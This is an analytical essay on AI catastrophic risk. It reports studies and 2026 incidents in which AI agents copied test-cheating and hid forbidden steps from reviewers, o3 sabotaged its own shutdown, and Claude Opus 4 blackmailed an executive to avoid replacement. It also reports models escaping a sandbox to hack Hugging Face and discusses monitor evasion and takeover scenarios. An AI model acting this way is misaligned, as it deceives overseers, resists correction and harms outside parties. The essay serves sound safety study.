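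A model's good answers about ethics don't prove that it has good goals, but its knowledge of ethics can still help in training. After a model learns to predict what people will write, developers reward it for acting as a helpful assistant. A model that already understands kindness can learn to be kind from fewer examples, but it can also learn to seem kind to the people who rate it. Which of these it learns depends on how often the raters reward one without the other.

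Belrose and Pope would say that if a system acts kindly in every situation it is likely to meet, it is kind in every way that matters in practice. Pessimists reply that one of those situations may be a real chance to take power. Both sides therefore need to know how well good behavior carries over from training to new situations.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reward hacking is useful evidence here because developers try to train it away and researchers can count how often it happens. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents to test whether agents pick up cheating from each other. Each agent got a programming problem and some tests for its code, one of which expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if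 they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent either failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent might write code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer.

Some agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier work, which marked each program as accepted or rejected. These are the results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments:

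| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on the previous problem, but none on this one | 70% |
| No cheat on either problem | 32% |

Even without an example to copy, a third of the agents in one experiment cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty file and weren't given the sentence.

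These agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. When the file added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. If the agents had simply wanted to pass every test by any means, most of them would have cheated even when they worked alone. Their behavior fits Belrose and Pope's picture of habits that depend on the situation better than it fits a hidden goal. This still isn't comforting, because it means a model can pass a test on its own and then misbehave in a team.

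Models also differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so the copying is not inevitable. Vaid warns that the ranking may depend on the setting, since other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The cheating didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the agents moved on to another problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results show how easily rule-breaking can spread under those conditions, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

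### What the models' reasoning contributed to the 2026 incidents

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the Claude models in all four of the company's break-ins were told that the test was a simulation with no internet access. Since their task was to hack a simulated target, the attacks alone are weak evidence of their goals. The important evidence is how they reasoned when there were signs that the target was real.

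Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models. One was "motivated reasoning", or reasoning toward a convenient conclusion. For example, a model might explain away evidence that a company is real because it would otherwise have to stop. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models but had not managed to remove them.

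The faults are closer to MIRI's prediction that systems would push past obstacles than to its prediction that they would have strange long-term goals. But a very powerful system with an ordinary goal would still be dangerous if it was willing to do enough harm to achieve it.

How often such behavior turns up depends on how one searches for it. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the first three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, about one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew of. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed a model that lied to its user without going online.

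The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a much higher rate. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs (21%) the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. This rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use, because the model was running without its usual safeguards on a task that called for hacking. But it shows that a model can behave badly at a low rate on average and still do so at a high rate in the situations where it would matter most.

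### Tests of deception and self-preservation

Pessimists predict that AI systems will resist shutdown. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research tested this by giving OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems and warning it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 when they didn't. The instruction made sabotage much less common, but o3 sometimes disobeyed it, even though the shutdown would only have kept it from finishing a few math problems.

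The same year, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often models blackmail people. In another version, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Tests may therefore understate how often a model would behave badly in a real situation.

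Newer models may do better on both tests, but they still sometimes deceive people in real work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for better ways of training other models. Monitors detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted the same work, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Others hid a forbidden step, such as using data from the test itself, so that an automated reviewer would approve their code.

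### Repairing the failures

The study's main result was encouraging. Chen and colleagues chose ten measurable failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. The agents could read earlier research and each other's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the researchers disqualified any that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions.

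The agents could see their scores on three to five tests for each failure, but they never saw the test questions and didn't know about another test at the end. On that hidden test, the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They improved behavior in nearly all of a separate set of longer conversations, in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure.

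Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers tackled. But the comparison unfairly favored the agents, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts at each failure, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas.

This result is better evidence than a high score on familiar questions because the test was hidden. It suggests that training can change a model's behavior in situations the training didn't cover, as Belrose and Pope would expect. When the agents worked on just one test, the improvement didn't carry over, so developers need to measure a failure in several ways before they can trust a fix.

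Most of the target models had only two to four billion weights, far too few for the long-term scheming that pessimists fear. The agents also had a score to improve. Nobody has a reliable score for whether a superintelligence is only pretending to care about people, so the agents couldn't work on that problem the same way.

### What today's systems can show about later ones

MIRI argues that tests like these can't show whether a superintelligence would be safe. Giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching won't show whether they would abuse real power. Engineers can trust crash tests because a car behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but the blackmail experiment suggests that AI models don't always do so.

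How much a clean test record shows depends on how well a deceptive system could keep pretending. Suppose you think a new model is equally likely to be well-meaning or only pretending to be. If a pretender would slip up in one test out of 100, then 500 clean tests reduce the chance that it is pretending to less than 1%. If it would slip up in only one test out of 100,000, the chance is still 49.9% after 500 clean tests. Today's models get caught fairly often, so we can still learn a good deal about them from testing. We will learn less about systems that are better at hiding things, unless researchers also get better at catching them.

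The evidence so far supports the pessimists' claim that training doesn't reliably produce the behavior developers want, but it gives much less support to the claim that the models have lasting goals of their own. Most of the failures happened when a model tried too hard to finish a task or copied behavior that seemed to be allowed. These faults could become catastrophic in a far more powerful system, but developers can study them now and have already reduced some of them.

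Pessimists should become less worried if models behave better as they become more capable, including when they believe nobody is watching and that they could gain by cheating. It would be especially good news if some researchers trained bad goals into very capable models and others, without being told what the goals were, reliably found and removed them.

Optimists should worry more if a model kept pursuing the same unwanted goal across unrelated tasks and tried to stop its developers from training the goal away. They should also worry more if fixes that worked on small models only taught larger ones to hide the problem. Such behavior would be much harder to explain as a bad habit or a badly designed test.

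## Can people keep control of systems more capable than themselves?

If training doesn't reliably give AI systems good goals, people need a way to correct the systems that turn out badly. The fourth step of the extinction argument is that people won't be able to correct or stop a superintelligence. The obvious reply is that people could switch it off.

### The chess comparison

In a New York Times essay, *How to Stop Superhuman A.I. Before It Stops Us*, Russell (2019) says that planning to switch off a superintelligent machine makes no more sense than planning to beat a superhuman chess program by playing better moves. The program has probably already considered any move you think of. A superintelligence with a reason to stay on would likewise work out how people might interfere and act first to stop them. The idea of switching machines off is older than the field of AI. Russell notes in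 *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that Alan Turing suggested turning off the power "at strategic moments" but had little confidence that it would work.

The comparison to chess fits a contest that has already begun between two opposed sides. Unlike chess players, AI developers design the opponent, decide what it can access, and choose whether to run it at all.

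Less capable people also often control more capable ones. A hospital administrator who couldn't remove an appendix can suspend a surgeon, and shareholders who couldn't run an airline can replace its chief executive. They don't have to outthink the expert on their own. The administrator can ask another surgeon to review a suspicious case, the courts deal with surgeons who commit crimes, and the surgeon needs a salary.

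Developers can have one AI system review another's work, much as one surgeon can review another's. But the second surgeon is about as good as the first and has no particular reason to cover for a colleague. No human reviewer would be as good as a superintelligence, and an AI reviewer might have the same faults as the system it was reviewing. The institutions that oversee human experts also fail fairly often. An accountant may steal for years before anyone notices, but the company usually survives, which is one reason people can live with imperfect oversight.

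*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares people and machines to companies and employees. Unlike an employee, who has their own interests, a machine has no inherent conflict with its owner. But nobody can write down in advance what the machine should do in every situation, just as no employment contract covers everything. This comparison is more hopeful than the chess one because people have some influence over what the machine is trying to do.

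The psychologist Steven Pinker is more hopeful still. He thinks dangerous behavior comes from particular goals, such as deposing one's masters, which developers can leave out. He also expects the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with the serious risks. Russell replies, as he did to LeCun, that machines will try to preserve themselves even if developers don't give them that goal. He adds that a safety culture works only because people point out what could go wrong. Russell is right about safety culture, but whether a machine will protect itself depends on what kind of goal it has.

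### Why a machine might resist being switched off

Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning about obstacles implies that most tasks give a system a reason to stay on, because it can't finish a task while it is off. Suppose a robot scores 1 point for delivering coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. The score doesn't depend on why the person wanted to stop the robot, even if the robot was about to spill the coffee on a child.

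Engineers could try to change a system's incentives. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists several proposals. One is to make the system indifferent, so that it scores the same whether or not people interfere. Another is to keep it from learning that anyone could shut it down. A third is to make it prefer being off, so that it shuts itself down as soon as it can do harm.

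Each proposal has a drawback. An indifferent system has no reason to disable the switch, but also no reason to keep it working. It is hard to keep a system ignorant of the switch if it is supposed to understand the world. A system that prefers to be off won't do much work once it is capable enough to be useful.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) says engineers want an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when doing so hinders their other goals. The theorems make the difficulty precise, but they don't show that the problem is insoluble, since a designer might find a way to do without one of the conditions.

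### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a different kind of goal, in which the machine tries to get people what they want while remaining unsure what that is. In their model, a robot is considering an action. A human knows how much the action is worth to them, but the robot can only estimate it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's score is the action's value to the human, or zero if the action doesn't happen.

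*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through Russell's example of an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value in that range equally likely.

- If Rob books without asking, the average result is 10.
- If Rob switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel and says yes, and in those cases it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

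So Rob does better by asking and has no reason to disable the switch. The gain of 8 is the harm that Alice's veto prevents, since the booking has a 40% chance of being bad for her, and a bad booking leaves her 20 worse off on average.

Rob should ask even if it is fairly confident. If the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, asking is never worse for the robot than acting alone, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

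The coffee robot loses points when someone switches it off, but Rob learns from Alice's refusal that the booking was a mistake. This reasoning resembles a theorem proved in 1967 by I. J. Good, who also proposed the intelligence explosion. Under certain assumptions, someone who wants the best average result should never expect to lose by getting free information before deciding. In his New York Times essay, Russell concluded that machines built this way would "always defer to humans", however intelligent they became.

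### Where the result fails

Real people sometimes give the wrong answer. Neth supposes that, with some small probability ε, Alice turns down a hotel she would like or accepts one she would hate. In the second example, where Rob is fairly confident, asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

If ε is more than about 1.2%, this is less than 40, and Rob books the hotel without asking. In the first example Rob is much less sure of itself, and the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, so Rob asks unless Alice is wrong more than about 31% of the time. Whether the machine defers therefore depends on how much it trusts its own judgment and hers.

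Sometimes a machine should ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a machine with mistaken beliefs might treat sensible adults like toddlers. Neth imagines a machine called Rob with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Rob is confident that people would be better off and expects any objection to be a mistake, so it goes ahead without asking.

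The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from describing human preferences exactly, because the machine would defer to people about anything the designers got wrong. But if people can make mistakes, designers have to give the machine the right starting beliefs about those preferences, which Neth thinks is probably just as hard. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey's similar result that a machine with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality can resist correction even if it has the kind of goal that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend.

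In the model, the robot can learn what Alice wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. For instance, the robot could read Alice's old hotel reviews.

The result can also fail when the machine knows something the human doesn't, even if the human never makes a mistake. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, but only the assistant knows which one the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

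| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer with the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user does best by refusing on an old system and agreeing on a new one, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, so the user benefits from being bypassed. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision correctly, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

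This suggests that better communication can help people stay in charge, but Garber and colleagues also found cases where it has the opposite effect. Letting the user and the assistant exchange a limited amount of information can make the assistant defer less often, and so can giving the user more information.

Uncertainty also makes machines less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is less sure than it should be waits more readily but achieves less, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. A company could therefore improve its product by making it more confident, which would add to the pressure to hand over decisions, a gradual process that Hendrycks describes.

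The biggest problem is that nobody knows how to give a modern AI model the goal of helping people while staying unsure what they want. Developers can't reliably give a model the goal of being honest, so they can't be relied on to give it this one. The off-switch game also assumes that the AI follows a rule for maximizing expected value, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of language models obviously corresponds to such a rule. The game does show that a machine with a goal need not resist shutdown, but it doesn't provide a way to build such a machine.

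### Judging work that people can't follow

Alice can say whether she likes a hotel. But if Rob has designed a power grid that she can't understand, her judgment of it may be right only half the time. In that case, with the numbers from the first example, asking her is worth 18 − 26 × 0.5 = 5, and going ahead without asking is worth 10. In the off-switch game, then, a machine has the least reason to defer to people when they don't understand its work, even though that is when they most need it to defer.

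Even if the machine still deferred, Alice's approval wouldn't protect anyone, because she would be as likely to approve a dangerous grid as a safe one. Training on human ratings has the same weakness, as MIRI argues, since raters who can't tell good work from bad will reward whatever looks good to them.

Some work is much easier to check than to do. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. A computer can check a long mathematical proof that no person has read, although people still have to make sure that the proof establishes the right statement. People can also judge some work by its results. Patients know little about surgical technique, but they can find out how many of a surgeon's other patients recovered.

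Judging by results is harder for a plan to reorganize an economy, because its worst effects might take 20 years to appear. It is useless for a plan that would end in disaster if it were wrong. People would have to ask other AI systems to evaluate the plan, and would then need to know whether to trust those systems.

Anthropic had to rely on an AI reviewer when it looked for cases in which its models had broken into real computers. A first scan of 481 million records flagged 9.2 million, far too many for people to read, so Anthropic had Claude review them. Claude found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but an earlier AI search had missed the set of records that contained the fourth. People can check a sample of Claude's verdicts, but even a sample of several thousand would probably miss a handful of serious cases among millions.

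Keeping control gets harder if the system is trying to fool its reviewers. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, one researcher told the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) that if companies build models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

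### Is there only one chance to get it right?

Engineers usually learn from failure. If a new kind of bridge falls down, investigators find out why, and the next one is stronger. Pessimists say that people can't learn to control superintelligence this way, because the first serious failure would leave nobody able to try again.

They also doubt that we could learn much from earlier successes. Every system tested so far has been too weak to take over the world. A system that wanted to take over but knew it would fail would have good reason to cooperate, so it would behave like a system with good intentions. The two would behave differently only once a takeover could succeed. Developers can stage a fake opportunity, but they can't be sure that a very capable system will believe it.

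The usual reply is that AI systems will go from harmless to unstoppable gradually. Suppose the first five dangerous models would have a 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 80% chance of taking over if they tried. If the first three all tried, the chance that all three would fail is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 75%. People would then probably see three failed attempts before they built a model with an even chance of taking over.

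A patient model would wait for better odds, but its developers might replace it within months, and the next model might have different goals. If a model has to choose between a 5% chance of success now and no chance later, it does better to try now. This reason for acting early disappears if the model expects its successors to share its goals, or if it can influence how they turn out.

Pessimists can answer that developers could see a failure without being able to fix its cause. They might train a model until it stopped making such attempts, without knowing whether it had become friendlier or just better at choosing when to act. The methods would also have to work the first time a system was able to take over.

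People sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Nobody had landed on the Moon before Apollo 11, but earlier missions had tested nearly every other part of the trip. Tests of AI systems can't be trusted in the same way, because a misaligned system might mislead the people testing it. Pessimists are right that people would get no second try at controlling the first system that could take over. But the more closely earlier systems resemble that one, and the more time people have to study them, the less likely the first try is to fail.

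### How fast AI is improving

Suppose researchers need six months to understand a failure and develop a fix. If a new generation of models arrives every year, the fix is ready before the next generation. If one arrives every two months, developers will have released three more generations by then, and the fix may no longer work.

AI could shorten the yearly schedule to something like the two-month one by speeding up its own development, though the bottlenecks Thorstad describes would limit the speedup.

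Some of the people in charge already think the pace is too fast. According to Mills, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing the company had published in a while. Hubinger leads work that has to keep up with new models, so he should know whether that work is falling behind. But neither statement measures how fast AI is improving, or how much of the progress is due to AI itself.

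Faster research could also make AI safer, as it did when agents found ways to reduce deception in small models. But it will help people keep control only if safety research speeds up as much as other AI research. It is much harder for AI companies to measure whether people could still correct a new model than to measure whether it is better at coding.

### The incidents of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. The company didn't yet know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said the agent was its own, as Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

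OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model that the company used only internally. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The research model was responsible for much of this activity. OpenAI's technical report calls the models' actions unintended and a by-product of trying to solve the test.

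OpenAI had some warning. In May, agents began communicating with each other in ways the company hadn't expected, and in early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage. Optimists hope to learn from smaller failures like these, but these incidents didn't prevent the larger one. OpenAI has since planned stronger isolation, more monitoring and changes to training. It also says that the safeguards on its released products would have identified the behavior as unsafe.

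The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three break-ins it reported on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In August, while preparing records for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found the fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January.

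People could still stop, retrain or replace the models in all of these incidents, so none was a loss of control. They were also failures of computer security, as the security specialists say. But they show a practical problem with relying on an off switch, which is that people won't use it until they know something is wrong. Hugging Face knew something was attacking it before it knew whose agent was responsible, and Anthropic took months to notice a break-in by its own model.

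In November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had been difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests, although the models did not yet far surpass people in nearly every field. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

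The sources were anonymous and the report doesn't describe the tests, so outsiders can't tell how serious the failures were. Worried employees may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. But two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as a few people with a grievance, and the companies didn't deny that there was a problem. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company might slow down or hold back, even if doing so hurt it.

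One option under discussion is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. That would make it harder for criminals to use them. But as Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in was already internal. Keeping models internal would also leave the decisions to executives who, some employees told Mills, have lost touch with how severe the risks are and may put profits first. For now, those executives can still decide not to train the next model, and Anthropic says it delayed training a recent one to improve security.

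## Could an AI system overpower humanity?

To take over, an AI system that escaped its developers would still have to become so powerful that governments could no longer stop it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 got out of their test environment, but people could still shut them down. Even a system that nobody could find would start without an army, factories or land. Pessimists expect a superintelligence to become powerful enough to take over because it would think much faster than people, make copies of itself that work closely together, and invent technology that people couldn't counter.

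### Speed, copying and invention

MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In a week they would do about 190 years of thinking. In his 2016 talk, Harris said electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do about 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. At that speed, a project six months ahead of its rivals would be 500,000 years ahead.

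Harris's figure is for the speed of circuits, not of thinking. If a machine's switches are a million times faster than neurons but it needs a thousand times as many steps to reach a conclusion, it thinks only a thousand times faster than a person. MIRI's figure of 10,000 is also an assumption. But today's models already write text and code far faster than anyone can type, so a large speed advantage is easy to believe.

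Raising and educating a scientist takes about 20 years, whereas an AI system can copy itself in minutes if it has computers to run the copies. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems could far outnumber people. Copies might also share a goal and pass on what they learn almost instantly. But running more copies and running them faster both take computing power, so a system with a fixed supply of chips has to trade one for the other.

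MIRI thinks technology would decide the conflict, as it would if a modern army fought one from the 11th century. But the modern army would bring its tanks and fuel. A modern engineer who arrived alone in the 11th century would know how an engine works, but might spend years trying to get decent steel. An escaped AI would be in the engineer's position, except that it would be surrounded by modern factories and might be able to buy from them or break into their computers.

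An AI system might not need new technology at first. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a statement by leading researchers, warns that AI systems could win people's trust, acquire money, influence important decisions and form alliances with people and other AI systems. Companies and armies might instead hand power to AI systems, as Hendrycks expects.

### How much the physical world slows things down

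Thinking faster doesn't speed up experiments, deliveries or construction. If a project takes people ten years, with nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for these things, a mind 10,000 times faster than ours would do the thinking in about eight hours but still need about a year to finish. A mind a million times faster than ours would do the thinking in about five minutes, and the project would still take about a year.

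More generally, if a share f of the work has to wait for the physical world and the rest goes s times faster, the whole project goes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster. When f is a tenth, this is always less than 10, however large s is. The same limit shrinks Harris's 500,000-year lead. If everyone's projects go ten times faster, a company that is six months ahead has a lead worth five years of progress at today's speed.

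A tenfold speedup would still be enormous. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps growing and nobody agrees to slow it down. An army from 1926 would have little chance against one from 2026. However, people could also use many of the new inventions as they appeared.

MIRI accepts that testing takes time, just as a car 100 times faster wouldn't let you shop for groceries 100 times faster, because of traffic and the time you spend in the store. But it expects a fast thinker to find ways to get by with fewer tests. Programmers at Google test a lot because they can try several designs a day, while engineers who build space probes can't, so they plan carefully and run cheap simulations first. A superintelligence could work as those engineers do on every project. In the example above, if better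 planning cut the waiting from a year to a month, the project would go nearly 120 times faster.

Kraus says that Yudkowsky and Soares argue a superintelligence would get more out of existing data, design its technology to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

Space probe engineers can rely on simulations because they know the laws of motion very well. Simulating a human body or an economy is much harder because nobody knows all the rules. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) used a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue that an AI system can improve its predictions only so much by modifying itself before it needs new data. Similarly, a person can't work out how a coin landed in a locked room just by thinking about it for longer.

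That is a good objection to the idea that a machine could become all-powerful just by thinking. But an escaped system could also read the huge amount of data that people have collected and barely studied, and pay people to run experiments.

### The takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on the story of an AI system called Sable. As Kraus summarizes it, Sable gets around its makers' safeguards, runs a copy of itself where nobody is watching, and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself until it is a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that build copies of themselves, covers the Earth with power plants, and sends probes into space.

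Yudkowsky and Soares want the story to show that software running on somebody else's computers could end up controlling the physical world, because readers who can't imagine how this might happen tend to assume it's impossible. They don't present the story as a forecast, since they don't claim to know which moves a superintelligence would make.

Unless each step in the story could really happen, it doesn't show that an AI system could overpower humanity. Kraus points out that people might have stopped Sable at every obstacle it gets past, for example with better security at AI companies and laboratories. In the story, intelligence agencies blame human hackers whenever they notice Sable's cyberattacks, and the plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI system. After the break-ins of 2026, investigators would surely consider whether an AI system was responsible.

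MIRI answers that a superintelligence could try many approaches at once, and only one has to work. But failed attempts can expose the system. Suppose it tries one plan at a time, and each plan has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of getting the system caught and shut down. Its overall chance of success is then 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, even if it never runs out of plans. Trying everything at once helps only if people can't use what they learn from one attempt to stop the others.

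### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied a narrower question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

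They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are so numerous and spread out that some would probably survive.
- **Pathogens.** They couldn't tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they couldn't rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI system would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
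- **Deliberate changes to the climate.** Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move toward the poles. But someone who secretly made enough of certain much stronger greenhouse gases could leave the Earth uninhabitable.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND as calling the climate scenario "a true extinction threat" that might disprove the hypothesis. RAND added that it was unclear how AI would help cause this. It also noted that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small group of survivors could die out in a later natural disaster.

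RAND concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to aim at it, control key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer thinks somebody could build such a system, perhaps without meaning to, but he opposes stopping AI development because people would lose its benefits.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that RAND had thought of. Its main objection is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. The group argues that once an AI system was in control, it could take as long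 as it liked to kill the rest.

The Dutch example makes conquest look too easy, because the German army had already invaded and most people could expect to live through an occupation. People who thought that surrender meant death would have more reason to keep fighting. Still, the reply is right that takeover requires much less than extinction. RAND gives good reasons to doubt that an AI system could easily kill everyone with the three methods it studied, but says little about whether one could seize power.

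### Power stations, chip factories and people

An AI system needs chips, electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people currently supply all of them. In the pathogen scenario, RAND expected that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, so an AI system that killed people before it could do without them would soon stop running.

An AI system that could plan would see that it still needed people and would wait before killing them, which would give them more time to discover it. But it could still rule the people it needed, like the tyrant in Thompson's model. It could pay power station workers with money it had earned or stolen, and they might not know who employed them. Dependence on people therefore protects them from early extinction much better than from takeover.

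People could cut off an AI system's power, but they depend on the same infrastructure. The "failure-mode analysis" in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces what would have to go wrong and which safeguards might prevent it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that organizations can keep the authority to switch off an AI system and still find that doing so would cause serious harm. If hospitals and food suppliers came to rely on the system, people would suffer as soon as it went down. Backup systems and staff who can still do the work by hand would make the AI easier to switch off.

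Robots could reduce AI's need for human workers. A separate RAND paper warns that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system, though it says existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. The robots would also need repairs, and somebody or something would have to make their parts. Fixing a machine in a data center is much easier than running the mines, refineries and chip factories needed to make it.

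In the book's story, Sable solves this problem with its microscopic factories, which are powerful because they keep doubling in number. If one gram of them doubled every day, there would be a billion tons after about 50 days. Bacteria show that tiny things can copy themselves, and some double much faster than that. But bacteria haven't covered the Earth, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Machines that could build whatever their designer wanted, out of ordinary materials and at that speed, might be far harder to make, or impossible.

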